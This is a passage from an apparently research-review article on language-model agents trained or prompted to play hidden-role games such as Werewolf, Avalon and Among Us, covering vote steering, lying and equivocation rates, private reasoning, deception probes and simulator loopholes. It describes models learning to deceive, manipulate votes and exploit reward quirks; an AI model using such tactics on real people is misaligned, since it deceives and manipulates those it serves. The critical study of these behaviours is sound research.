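The first column may overstate the Minion's influence. Because the Minion chooses its own target, it can score more hits by picking someone the others already suspect, without changing anyone's mind. The researchers allowed this choice because the software might have picked a target that nobody could plausibly accuse.

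The second column doesn't have this problem because it counts only the other players' votes. Those players did not learn, so a real rise in votes that spare the Werewolf has to come from something the Minion said. The rise is large for DeepSeek-7B, but for the three models at the bottom of the table it is between three and four points, which could easily be noise.

The ranking of the models is also uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on vote steering four times, target hits rose by 16.5, 7.0, 26.3 and 10.9 points. All four gains are positive, so the effect seems real for this model. But the best run nearly matched DeepSeek-7B, and the worst was close to GLM-4-9B.

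The Avalon experiment measures influence more cleanly because the message is the only new information players see between the two votes. After reading it, players became more likely to vote in the intended direction. Having the same players read a neutral message would show how much of the shift came from the argument and how much from being asked to vote again. The reward does not depend on whether the message is true, so the gains could come from honest argument as well as bluffing.

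Messages grew longer in all four repeated vote-steering runs, which suggests that Qwen2.5-7B persuaded others partly by writing more. DeepSeek-7B, however, became more persuasive in Avalon while writing less.

Influence can also do harm when a player is wrong about whom to trust. Zhang and colleagues gave untrained models extra instructions and had them play the village side in Werewolf. Qwen3-4B won 21% of its games without the instructions and 12% when told to plan how to influence others. When the instructions also told it to keep track of whom it suspected, it won 34%.

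### The Assassin who stopped talking

Zhang and colleagues repeated the Avalon training with the player's role held fixed, and compared the Assassin with Merlin, an ordinary Resistance member and the other Spy. Only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily from wins and losses alone.

The Assassin also stopped saying much. During missions and votes, it often just agreed briefly, and it seemed to save its effort for guessing Merlin's identity at the end. A human observer might conclude that it was staying quiet to avoid suspicion.

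The researchers' simpler explanation is that the guess often decides the game, so the reward provides a strong training signal for the guess and a very weak one for any earlier remark. Talking didn't help the Assassin much, so it learned not to talk.

Messages can also get shorter as a side effect of training. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on simple two-player games by having them play themselves. When the training algorithm did not adjust for the different results each player position could expect, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their scores on reasoning tests fell. The Assassin's results improved as it became quieter, so a similar collapse is unlikely to fully explain its silence, but some of that silence may have had no strategic purpose.

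The reported curves show the Assassin's win rate and the length of its messages, but not how often it identified Merlin. Researchers could have the original and trained models guess Merlin from the same finished games, none of which either model had played in. If the trained model guessed better, it had learned to read the other players. Researchers could also make the trained Assassin write messages as long as those it wrote before training. If its side then won less often, saying less was part of its strategy.

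Silence may have been unusually safe because the other players ran on fixed models, which could not learn to distrust someone who agreed with everything the way experienced human players probably would.

### Training a whole side

Zhang and colleagues then combined the rewards for reading and influence and trained all the players on one side together. The reward did not include winning the game. The win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from about 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from almost zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon.

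These results are much better than those from rewarding wins alone, but these experiments also trained a whole team, while the earlier ones trained one player among fixed teammates. Training a whole team on wins alone would show how much the new rewards contributed. Zhang and colleagues say that preliminary runs with win rewards were unstable, but they don't give the results.

The win rate is also not fully independent of the reward, because the players earned extra reward for intermediate events such as voting out an enemy or choosing a good mission team. In Werewolf, the village wins by voting out the Werewolves, so rewarding each of these votes is close to rewarding the win.

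The researchers tested the trained village in nine-player Werewolf against nine different models, with 100 games each, to see whether it had only learned to beat one opponent. Its win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B, which is good evidence that its strategy did not depend on how one particular opponent played.

It could still depend on the village's own habits. Every villager ran on the same trained model and every Werewolf on a different one, so the villagers might have recognised one another by their writing style. The passwords in RLupus worked similarly, and in both cases the opponents never learned to copy the signal. The villagers' stated suspicions were only moderately accurate (0.52 to 0.64 on the scale described above), so they did not spot every Werewolf from the first message. But even an imperfect clue could help a group that votes together.

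Researchers could check for this by having the trained model rewrite the Werewolves' messages in its own style without changing their content. If the village then won much less often, its earlier success had depended on villagers recognising the trained model's style. Researchers could also test this by replacing a few of the trained villagers with people or other models.

### Human ratings

Zhang and colleagues also collected 178 ratings of complete nine-player games, half with the original model playing the villagers and half with the trained one. The raters did not know which model was playing. They saw everyone's roles and the villagers' private reasoning, and scored each game from 1 to 5.

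| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 |
| Reading other players | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| Human-like play | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| Strategic correctness | 1.21 | 2.38 |

In 74 matched pairs of games, the trained model scored higher overall in 42, lower in seven and the same in the rest. The difference in human-like play could be due to chance. Trained players still repeated accusations and changed their suspicions abruptly.

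The paper calls the raters human participants, but some may have been language models. It refers to a "scalable evaluator" and repeats the analysis without the games in which Qwen3.7-Plus played the Werewolves, because that evaluator overlapped with the opponent. The 74 pairs account for 148 of the 178 ratings, so if a model rated all the paired games, people supplied only about 30.

The raters could also see who had been voted out. They had instructions not to give a high score just because the village won, but it is hard to judge a decision fairly after learning how it turned out. Since the trained model always played the village, the ratings can't show whether it had become a better deceiver.

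### Opponents that do not adapt

The fixed opponents make these experiments easier to interpret, because any lasting change in the results must come from the trained player. They also limit what the results show, since the player can improve by exploiting a weakness that an adaptive opponent would soon correct.

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent. A model trained against a fixed version of Google's Gemini won none of its games near the start and 62.5% near the end, but its gains on reasoning tests levelled off and stayed smaller than those from self-play. They concluded that the model had learned to exploit its opponent. One of their three games was Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which heavy bluffing works against an opponent who folds too often but loses to one who starts calling.

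A Minion trained against fixed voters could develop the same problem, for example by learning that a certain model votes with whoever accuses first or writes the longest message. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements show that votes changed after a message but not why, and that success against language models does not establish success against people. They add that if both sides learned at once, their strategies might escalate or cycle.

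In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zhang and colleagues (a different team) also used a frozen model, Qwen2.5-72B, to reward influence. They trained another model to rewrite messages so that the next player would be more likely, as predicted by Qwen, to give the kind of reply the speaker wanted. When every villager in Werewolf used the rewriting model, the village won 26 of 50 games, compared with nine of 50 without it. When the werewolves used it, they won 44 of 50, compared with 40 without it.

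Most of the village's gain came from making welcome replies more likely. Rewarding the model only for making unwelcome replies less likely left the results unchanged. This makes sense because the next player can avoid a few unwelcome replies in many ways that don't help the speaker. The rewritten messages also tended to get longer during training.

In a small test of this method with people, sixteen volunteers each played five games of Werewolf with six agents drawn from a mixed pool. Adding the rewriting model to the strongest existing agent reduced the votes it received from humans from 0.54 to 0.39 per game and raised its win rate from 41.3% to 44.1%. Each type of agent probably filled only about 80 seats, so the difference in win rate could easily be chance. The fall in votes suggests that the rewritten messages did not put people off, but with so few games it is weak evidence that they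 were more persuasive.

### When winning is a strong enough signal

A rough calculation shows why rewarding influence directly makes such a difference. Suppose a certain kind of message raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. A researcher would need about 9,800 games with the message and 9,800 without it to detect this effect reliably from wins and losses. If the same message raises the chance that a particular vote goes the right way from 40% to 60%, fewer than 100 of each would be enough. A training algorithm has to learn which messages help from the same noisy results, although it does not run statistical tests.

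The red soldier in *Rescue the General* was in an even worse position. Without the bonus, it avoided defeat in fewer than one game in ten, so it had few successes to learn from, and each followed a long series of moves. The Assassin, by contrast, made its most important decision last, and that decision usually determined the result.

Green also succeeded without a bonus, perhaps because looking suspicious had immediate consequences. A soldier that blue shoots can't harvest any more trees. Jiang and colleagues also made progress in Werewolf with a reward based on winning, but only after they had trained their model to imitate human games, and they used another model to filter out bad messages.

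When a reward for wins alone fails to produce deception, it is hard to tell whether deception was useless or just too hard to discover. An experiment could test this by training agents with a deception bonus, then removing the bonus and continuing to train on wins alone. If the agents kept deceiving, and lost more often when prevented from doing so, then deception was useful and the original training had failed to find it. If they stopped deceiving, the result would be harder to interpret, because training on a noisy reward can also destroy useful skills, as happened to the Among Us model that lost its ability to identify impostors.

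## Language models that play without training on the game

Sarkar and colleagues found that impostors counter-accused even without impostor training. Other researchers have studied language models with no training on the game at all, and their results are a useful baseline. If an ordinary model already accuses innocent players and backs up its teammates, training can't fully explain why a trained model does the same. It can explain a change, such as accusing more often or fooling more listeners. The comparison is rough because these studies mostly use different models and rules from the training experiments.

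### What impostors say in meetings

Milkowski and Weninger had copies of one model, Meta's Llama 3.2, play a text version of Among Us with four to eight players. They ran 100 games for each of 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors. In each meeting, the survivors had three rounds of discussion before voting. The games produced more than a million tokens of meeting dialogue.

The researchers first had Google's Gemini sort 34,882 messages by purpose, using categories from speech act theory. Directives are attempts to get listeners to do something, such as check a room together. Representatives are claims presented as fact, including sightings, alibis and accusations. Directives made up 99.3% of crewmates' messages and 98.1% of impostors', while representatives made up 0.5% and 1.7%.

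It would be strange if players trying to find a killer almost never reported a sighting or accused anyone. Each message got only one label, so "I saw Red by the body, let's vote Red out" may have counted as a directive. The labels were also unstable, as Gemini labelled every message three times and gave only 40.9% of them the same label each time. If all three runs had put 98% of messages in the same category, they would have agreed on at least 94%, so at least one run must have distributed its labels very differently. The small gap between impostors and crewmates is therefore weak evidence that they talked differently.

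The second set of labels covers types of deception. Equivocation made up 91%, as mentioned earlier, outright falsehoods 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. These labels were more stable. But the published list has no category for honest messages, and the results cover crewmates as well as impostors, so some of the equivocation may be innocent vagueness.

Milkowski and Weninger also report that deception increased under social pressure. They measure pressure by the number of ejections in a game, which had a correlation of 0.57 with the number of equivocal messages. However, every ejection requires a meeting, and every meeting gives the players three more rounds to speak, so games with more ejections would contain more equivocation even if nobody felt any pressure. A better measure would be the share of an impostor's messages that were evasive before and after someone accused it. In the discussions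 before an ejection, 1.2% of impostors' messages were representatives, which was more than for crewmates but less than the impostors' usual 1.7%, so this isn't evidence that impostors became more defensive.

None of the types of deception predicted who won. An extra equivocal message left the odds of winning unchanged, and falsehoods were too rare for a modest effect to show up. Discussion length also made little difference, but crews won more often in games with more ejections.

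### Deceiving by movement

The impostors played by Llama could also kill unseen or move through vents, but Milkowski and Weninger analysed only what the impostors said. Ahn and colleagues labelled both speech and movement in their Minecraft version of the game, which has two impostors and six crewmates. Their first experiment consisted of 192 games. In each game, either GPT-4.1-mini or Qwen3.6-27B controlled all eight players, and the researchers varied the memory, planning and other software around the model.

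A separate copy of Qwen then went through each game twice. The first time, it searched the log of moves for acts such as pretending to do a task. The second time, it read the meetings and the players' reasons for their votes, along with nearby log entries that could contradict an alibi or a claimed sighting. This let the researchers follow a deception from one phase to the next, for example from a killing and an escape to a false alibi in the following meeting.

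Qwen found about 11,200 deceptive acts, 60% of them in movement and other actions. The most common were pretending to do a task (2,194), stalking a victim (1,803) and accusing an innocent player (1,610).

The surrounding software produced some of this behaviour. Before every attack, it made the impostor look behind for witnesses and then ahead for the target, so the 618 "witness-aware" kills partly reflect a built-in routine. It also gave each player a running record of where the others were. When impostors had to rely on their first-person view, they killed nobody in ten games.

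Ahn and colleagues found that impostor wins correlated more strongly with non-verbal acts than with verbal ones. The correlation was 0.43 for witness-aware kills, 0.41 for fleeing afterwards and 0.16 for accusing innocent players. But impostors win mainly by killing crewmates, so anything that accompanies a kill will be more common in games they win, whether or not it deceives anyone. Comparing games with the same number of kills would help to separate the effect of deception from the effect of killing.

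The crewmates won 105 games, 98 by finishing their tasks and only seven by voting out both impostors in meetings. The impostors may have deflected suspicion well, or the crewmates may have used discussion poorly.

The study also includes one trained agent, a crewmate running on the small model Qwen3.5-9B, which learned by imitating recorded games rather than by reinforcement learning. Imitating games that crewmates had won raised its win rate against three impostor models from 25% to 56%, 13% to 50% and 13% to 38%. But the crewmate had mostly learned to finish tasks, and against the weakest impostors, the share of impostors the crew ejected fell from 44% to 25%. A version that imitated only correct votes caught the two stronger impostors more often but won less often. These figures are rough because each comparison used only 16 games, and they don't cover learning to deceive because no impostor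 was trained.

### How often do models lie?

Studies of models that weren't trained on the game disagree sharply about the form the models' deception takes. The table breaks down spoken deception by type in three of these studies, with similar categories grouped.

| Study | False statements | Withheld information | Vague, slanted or distracting statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milkowski and Weninger | 2% | 1% | 91% |
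| Ahn and colleagues | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 10% | 45% | 45% |

Ahn and colleagues suggest that their impostors had less need to hedge because they could manage suspicion through their actions. This might explain why the impostors deceived less in speech, but not why they mostly made false statements when they did.

Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. Ahn and colleagues count an impostor's accusation of an innocent player as a false statement even when the wording is tentative. One of their examples begins "Maybe we should watch Jason closely", which Milkowski and Weninger might have called equivocation. Ahn and colleagues also count noncommittal speech as withheld information, although moving it would raise the last column only from 1% to 8%. The models differ too. Applying both sets of labels to the same transcripts would show how much of the gap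 is due to labelling.

In the Werewolf games that Agarwal and colleagues ran, the speakers labelled their own statements. On average, 57.5% of listeners flagged an omission as deceptive and 40.1% flagged a fabrication. These figures suggest the opposite of the researchers' conclusion that omissions tend to go unnoticed while fabrications attract attention. The amount of data is also unclear. The study reports 100 games, but its 324 analysed statements, at an average of 32.4 per game, would come from only ten.

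In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) distinguish lying from deception. A lie is an intentionally false statement, while deception is any statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead others for the agent's benefit. Changing the subject to something true can be deceptive without being a lie. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini score each step of 400 games from 1 to 10 for lying and for deception. Few scores fell in the middle of the scale, so they used the scores as yes-or-no labels. Crewmates almost never lied, and impostors sometimes told the truth, perhaps to gain trust.

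*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses the same game environment with seven models and a stricter test. Another model compared each public statement with what the speaker knew, and the researchers kept only statements that got the same verdict twice. Crewmates lied so rarely that the researchers had to create examples by instructing the models to assert particular falsehoods.

This result is compatible with the 15% of false claims that Yuan and colleagues found among crewmates, because a false claim can be an honest mistake. The crewmates that Sarkar and colleagues trained seem unusual by comparison, because they often invented evidence against the right player, which untrained crewmates seem to do rarely. The reward for persuasion may explain this, but their model was also far smaller and more prone to confusion.

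### Contests between models

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games in which 18 models filled seven seats at random, two of them for impostors. They rated the models with Elo, the system used in chess. An impostor with rating R, facing crewmates with an average rating of C, has an expected chance of winning of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − R)/400)).

After the game, its rating changes by 32(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is its expected chance of winning. An impostor rated 1600 against crewmates averaging 1500 should win 64% of the time, so it gains about 12 points for a win and loses about 20 for a defeat.

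The researchers call this rating "Deception Elo", but it measures winning as an impostor by any means, including efficient killing. Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on other tasks tended to have much higher ratings as impostors, but not as crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in AI has improved models' ability to deceive more than their ability to detect deception.

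The design may exaggerate this difference. An impostor is one of two players on its team, while a crewmate is one of five. Even if a model were equally good at both roles, its skill would affect the result less when it played a crewmate, so crewmate ratings would tend to stay closer together.

In their second experiment, Ahn and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each side a single model. Twelve models played 1,152 games, covering every possible pairing. Models that won more as impostors also tended to win more as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71. Gemini-3-flash was the best impostor, winning 71% of its games, and the two weakest won 37%.

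The best impostors used different tactics. The two strongest Gemini models relied heavily on faking tasks, while Kimi-K2.5, which came second with 67%, faked far fewer tasks and lied more in meetings. Each model played only 96 games as the impostors, so the order of the top three could be due to chance.

Saad and colleagues had more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, read simulated Avalon discussions and identify the hidden team, rather than play the game. A small model trained for the task matched Opus and beat the rest. The speakers in the discussions followed assigned tactics, so the result is little evidence of how the newer models would bluff.

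Ahn and colleagues also counted alliances and betrayals in the 192 games of the first experiment. Impostors supported a teammate's claims 811 times and coordinated movements with a teammate 374 times. They accused or framed a teammate 92 times and planned to sacrifice one only once. The rules put the impostors on the same side, and the impostors knew who their partners were, so these counts are not evidence that models form alliances by themselves.

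In the contest between models, the impostors that betrayed teammates were mostly weak players. The three worst impostors did so about once every two games and the three best about once every 12. In one game, an impostor voted for its partner. The partner asked why the impostor didn't vote for itself, then voted for it in return. Ahn and colleagues regard this as a breakdown in coordination, not a sacrifice. Betraying a teammate can still be a clever way to look innocent, as when one of the Werewolves described earlier voted against a partner the Seer had exposed.

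### Taking away the hints

Some researchers come close to prompting models for the behaviour they then observe. Agarwal and colleagues instructed Werewolves to conceal their identities and mislead the other players, so the Werewolves lied partly because they were told to. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso gave only the rules, without examples, suggested tactics or personalities, but the list of actions available to impostors included one called "Fake Task".

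Ahn and colleagues tested the effect of giving the impostor tactical advice. In one version of the meeting prompt, they called the impostor a skilled liar and told it to invent a specific alibi, frame one player and turn suspicion back on any accuser. In the other, they gave it only the rules, its role and the instruction not to be discovered. Impostors won 40 of 96 games with the advice and 47 of 96 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

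The effect also seemed to vary between models. Qwen3.6-27B won less often with the advice, while GPT-4.1-mini did about equally well either way. In a follow-up with two other models, Gemini-3-flash won 38% of its games with the advice and 27% without it, and Gemma4-31B won 60% with it and 50% without it. None of these differences is large enough to be convincing on its own.

Some hints remained even with the shorter prompts. The part of the software that chose the impostor's next action still recommended faking tasks to blend in, and another part mentioned that reporting one's own kill can deflect suspicion, so neither behaviour can be counted as unprompted.

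The impostors' statements in meetings are better evidence. All the impostors in the contest between models had the shorter meeting prompt, yet the three best and the three worst both accused innocent players a little over seven times per game. So a trained model that accuses innocent players may be doing what many models do as soon as they are told they are the impostor.

A language model can use strategies from its training data even when the prompt contains no hints. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso point out that their models' training data probably included descriptions of Among Us and of how deception helps impostors. They also say the game measures the ability to deceive, not a willingness to do so elsewhere. Researchers could reduce the influence of strategy guides by inventing a game in which accusing others usually backfires. Continued accusations would probably be a habit from training,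 while a model that stopped making them would be responding to the new rules.

### Does private reasoning reveal a plan?

Many of these agents write private thoughts that the other players can't see. In an example from Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, an impostor running on Llama 3.3 wrote that it should blend in and might comment on other players' movements to make them look suspicious. It then told the meeting that Orange had gone to Weapons and seemed to disappear. The private text makes this remark look like deflection rather than an ordinary observation, though it may have been true.

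Private text is weaker evidence if the agent wrote it after choosing the action. In Ahn and colleagues' software, the model gives its chosen action before the reason and, in meetings, its public message before the explanation, so the reasons may only justify a choice already made.

Some agents also wrote a longer-term strategy every five steps, which the software included in later prompts. In one game, two impostors got an innocent player ejected, then held off killing for eight steps while they faked tasks and watched for targets. They wrote in their plans that another kill might lose them the game. Soon after the eight steps, they killed again and won. The plans may have shaped what they did, but Ahn and colleagues chose this game as an illustration. To test this, researchers could replay the game many times from the same point with a different plan.

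A model's written plans are better evidence of how it plays when they can be checked against the game log. Ahn and colleagues had GPT-5-mini replay one set of 24 games as the impostors with more reasoning before each decision, and its win rate fell from 58% to 21%. In its plans, the model repeatedly put off attacks until there were no witnesses, and only two of its five wins involved a successful kill. The extra reasoning seems to have made it too cautious.

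Private text can also show that an apparent strategy was a mistake. In another game, an impostor running on Qwen3.5-9B called off an attack, which might have looked like patience. It had written in its notes that it saw two witnesses, Herobrine and Alex, but neither was in the game. The same model sometimes revealed its role in public. When another player claimed in a meeting that the model was dead, it replied that it was the impostor and was standing right there.

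Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also looked for deception in a model's internal activity, using probes trained on examples of honesty and dishonesty from outside the game. They measured how often the probes ranked a deceptive action above an honest one, where 50% is chance. The rate was 65% when the probes used only the chosen action and 95% when they also used the private reasoning. For public speech alone, the rate was 98%.

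These scores may partly reflect how well the probes detect impostors rather than deception, because the deception labels nearly matched the players' roles. *Telling FIBS* allows researchers to separate deception from role by including truthful impostors and lying crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tried to make impostors more honest by altering internal features associated with honesty and deception. Small changes had no visible effect, and larger ones made the model hallucinate. The features could help identify an impostor, but the experiment did not show that the model used them to decide when to deceive.

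## How to tell a strategy from an artefact

When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the Among Us crewmates at the same time, the crewmates sometimes learned to say nothing in meetings, producing only a line break when their turn came. The impostor had not learned this habit and kept talking, so the crewmates voted out whoever spoke and won almost every game.

The crewmates also learned to wait in the starting room instead of doing their tasks. A waiting crewmate sees everything that happens in the room, so the impostor could either kill in front of witnesses or leave, and the crewmates voted out anyone who left.

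Both habits work only if every crewmate shares them and the impostor doesn't know about them, although they would look like excellent teamwork in a log of the votes. Suppose three crewmates and the impostor are alive at a meeting. If all three crewmates keep silent, the impostor is the only speaker and gets three votes. Now suppose one of the three is replaced by a crewmate who talks and votes for the impostor, and the impostor votes for that crewmate. If the two silent crewmates each vote for one of the two speakers at random, the group ejects the impostor a quarter of the time and the innocent speaker a quarter of the time, and otherwise the vote is a tie. If the impostor also learns to keep quiet, the crewmates can no longer use silence to tell who is innocent.

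Sarkar and colleagues kept one crewmate frozen so that agents could no longer reliably win by voting out whoever spoke or left the room.

Training also damaged the agents' language. When the language penalty was too weak, the agents produced random tokens, which an observer might take for a secret code. Replacing these tokens with other random ones would test this, because the crew should win less often if the originals carried information. The agents' play also stopped improving, which suggests that the tokens carried no information.

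In other runs, the agents began to produce the tokens for game actions in conversation. They chose their moves by producing these tokens, and rewarding good moves had made the tokens more probable everywhere, including in meetings. Training the model to predict its next observation fixed this.

Sarkar and colleagues could recognise these failures because they knew how the agents had trained. With other behaviours it is less obvious whether an agent has learned a strategy, so researchers have to test other explanations.

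### Private conventions and unfamiliar partners

The standard test for a private convention comes from research on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other hints about colour or rank and try to play the cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Agents that train together can give a hint an extra meaning. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), "blue" means that the partner should play the first card from the left. An agent that hadn't trained with them would take it as a hint about blue cards.

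For *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents by the same method, varying only the random seed and network design, and had every pair play 10,000 games. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with the other agents. In one mismatch, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

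A simpler game shows where the problem comes from. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and always score 1. Strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, the only one they can single out without having met.

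Hu and colleagues' training method, other-play, steers agents towards choices of this kind. It looks for the policy that maximises

E_φ[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two partners' policies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping the colours in Hanabi. If the partner's colours keep changing, a secret meaning for "blue" is useless. Other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with an agent from ordinary self-play. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second.

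Other-play removes only conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. One of the agents it produced used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works however the colours are swapped. In hidden-role games, the method should prevent fixed passwords like those in RLupus, where the symbols are interchangeable, but not the silent meetings, because silence and speech aren't interchangeable.

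The designers also have to know which relabellings leave the game unchanged. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding these relabellings is computationally hard. They instead trained a series of agents, each learning to play with a simpler one. Hu and colleagues had tried something similar without success, but the approach worked well when all the agents trained at the same time.

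Conventions also arise without neural networks. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes 30 runs of counterfactual regret minimisation, the algorithm behind DeepRole, on a tiny version of Hanabi. Separate runs learned different conventions, and players from different runs failed to coordinate.

Melting Pot extends this kind of test to games with opponents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* compares the problem to one facing a maker of self-driving cars, which can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Some tests therefore put a few strangers among the trained agents, to see whether the group still cooperates. Others put a few trained agents among strangers, to see whether they can adapt to other customs. A third kind uses copies of one agent for every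 player, which exposes groups that depend on a fixed division of labour. Agents that score well in training can still fail these tests. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, agents that met strangers did hardly better than random play in several games, including a cooking game and a version of capture the flag.

To apply the idea to Among Us, researchers could train several crews separately and then mix their members. A mixed crew might lose because one of its members plays badly, so researchers should compare its results with those of each original crew. If two crews both win most of their games but a mixture of them doesn't, incompatible habits are probably the reason. Researchers should also check whether the behaviour itself persists in mixed crews, since crewmates might stop moving in pairs and still win.

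DeepRole was tested in this way when it played Avalon with people, and it won at least as often as a human in the same seat. This shows that its general play did not depend on familiar partners, but nobody checked whether, when playing Merlin, it rejected safe teams as often with humans as with familiar partners.

### Rewards, rules and loopholes

Agents can also learn behaviour that works only because of how the designers built the game. A well-known case is the simulated hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). The agents received no direct reward for touching objects, but after about 25 million games the hiders learned to build shelters from them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in.

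The agents also exploited the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about unexpected behaviour, describes how the agents learned to run away forever. After the researchers fixed that, the agents learned to "surf" on top of boxes.

The seekers in the hide-and-seek game exploited a loophole, but someone who knew only that they were winning might have credited them with clever searching. Closing the loophole and retraining the agents shows whether their success depended on it. Varying the environment during training also helps, because a trick that depends on one layout stops working. The original researchers found that the agents went through much the same series of strategies as long as the environment varied.

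In hidden-role games, the first thing to check is which behaviours the shaping rewards already encourage. Kopparapu and colleagues tried versions of *Hidden Agenda* in which crewmates needed 32 or 40 fuel cells to win. If each cell earned 0.25 points on collection and 0.25 on delivery, crewmates who won by refuelling would each earn an average of four or five points along the way, at least as much as the four points for winning.

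This arithmetic makes the crewmates' voting look more like a strategy. In the runs where voting came to dominate, the crewmates abandoned their tasks for voting, although the shaping rewards favoured the tasks. They received no shaping reward for voting correctly, though a quick vote does bring the points for winning sooner, and crewmates who stay away from the fuel may avoid the penalty for being frozen.

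The impostor's behaviour is harder to interpret because freezing crewmates raises its score even when it loses. An impostor that goes to jail scores −2 if it has frozen two crewmates and −4 if it has frozen no one. Retraining without the reward for freezing would show whether the impostor still learned to freeze people, and whether it became more careful about witnesses.

Sarkar and colleagues compared different rewards, and their crewmates shared suspicions even without the speaking reward. They also tested the agents on some combinations of rooms, tasks and players not seen in training, and win rates did not change sharply. They did not report whether the agents still accused one another in the same ways.

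### The luck of one training run

Repeating the training with new random seeds is a check for luck, but a few repetitions are weaker evidence than one might expect. A behaviour that appears in only 37% of training runs will still turn up in three runs out of three about 5% of the time. A behaviour that appears in only 74% of runs will turn up in ten out of ten about as often.

Repeating training is most useful when researchers measure the behaviour in every run. Zhang and colleagues trained a model four times to identify Werewolves, and its score rose each time, by 14.8 to 35.7 percentage points, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear, though its size is uncertain. Sarkar and colleagues trained their crewmates three times and reported the range of win rates, but they illustrated the crewmates' accusations only with examples. Crewmates from different runs could have similar win rates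 but talk quite differently.

Luck can also affect which game settings researchers choose. Kopparapu and colleagues chose theirs from up to 128 combinations after running each once, so they may have picked one whose single run happened to be unusually varied. Their ten later runs are much better evidence because they came after that choice.

### Habits inherited from text

Language models bring habits with them, such as a preference for certain names or seats. A swapping test can detect these. The researchers take a recorded situation, exchange the names throughout, and ask the model to act again. If σ is the exchange, a model that ignores names should satisfy

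π(σ(a) | σ(τ)) = π(a | τ),

where τ is everything the player has seen and a is an action. If the model accuses Green with probability 0.6 in the original, it should accuse Red with probability 0.6 once Red and Green have changed places. Other-play uses the same kind of relabelling during training.

Swapping seats takes more care. Speaking last is a real advantage, so researchers have to change a player's number without changing when that player speaks.

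A model that passes the swapping test may still be repeating a tactic from its training text, such as accusing its accuser whatever the names are. Comparing it with the same model before training on the game helps to check for this. Both versions should face the same recorded situations, because otherwise each will respond to a different conversation. For example, if the untrained impostors in Among Us had met only untrained crewmates, they might have had few accusations to copy, and the trained impostors would have seemed to invent the counter-accusation.

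### Opponents that learn

The silent crewmates did so well partly because the impostor in the first round of training could not learn. An impostor that trained against them would soon have had a reason to stop talking. Any tactic that agents learn against fixed opponents, including the vote steering that Zhang and colleagues rewarded, may likewise work partly because those opponents cannot learn.

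However, an opponent's failure to find a weakness doesn't prove that there is none. *Melting Pot 2.0* estimated the best possible score on each test by training agents called exploiters directly against the unfamiliar players for a billion steps. In some tests the exploiters did no better than random play. In five tests of a repeated game based on rock-paper-scissors, exploiters trained with one algorithm failed, and the researchers replaced them with exploiters trained with another, which did well. A team that had tried only the first algorithm might have concluded that the players were almost unbeatable.

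When both sides train together, the winners' tactics can survive only because the losing side gets too little reward to keep improving, as may have happened in *Hidden Agenda*. A better test is to hold the trained agents fixed and train several new opponents against them, preferably by different methods and with some early successes to learn from.

### Patterns created by the analysis

Sometimes the agents have no special habit at all, and the apparent pattern comes from how researchers chose or sorted the data. Sorting crewmates by distance makes one pair look close, and comparing survivors with eliminated players favours whatever takes time to do. Searching through many possible behaviours has a similar effect. If researchers test 20 unrelated behaviours and none of them is real, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% standard is

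1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The remedy is to choose the measure before looking at the results and to work out what chance alone would produce. Researchers can still explore part of the data first. Kopparapu and colleagues could have used five of their ten games to find the closest pair of crewmates, then measured the distance between the same two agents in the other five, keeping track of them as their colours changed. Being the closest pair in the first five games would not automatically make them the closest in the rest.

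### How four studies fare

The table applies these tests to one behaviour from each of four studies. "Partly" means that the study made a relevant comparison but left an important gap, and "not run" means that it reports no such test for that behaviour.

| Test | Sarkar and colleagues: crewmates share suspicions | Kopparapu and colleagues: crewmates form pairs | Jiang and colleagues: Werewolves conceal their role | Zhang and colleagues: the Minion steers votes |
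|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar partners | Partly | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Reward removed or rules varied | Passed | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Training repeated | Partly | Failed | Not run | Passed |
| Comparison with the untrained model | Passed | Does not apply | Not run | Passed |
| Opponents that adapt | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not run |
| Measure fixed in advance, with a baseline | Not run | Failed | Failed | Partly |

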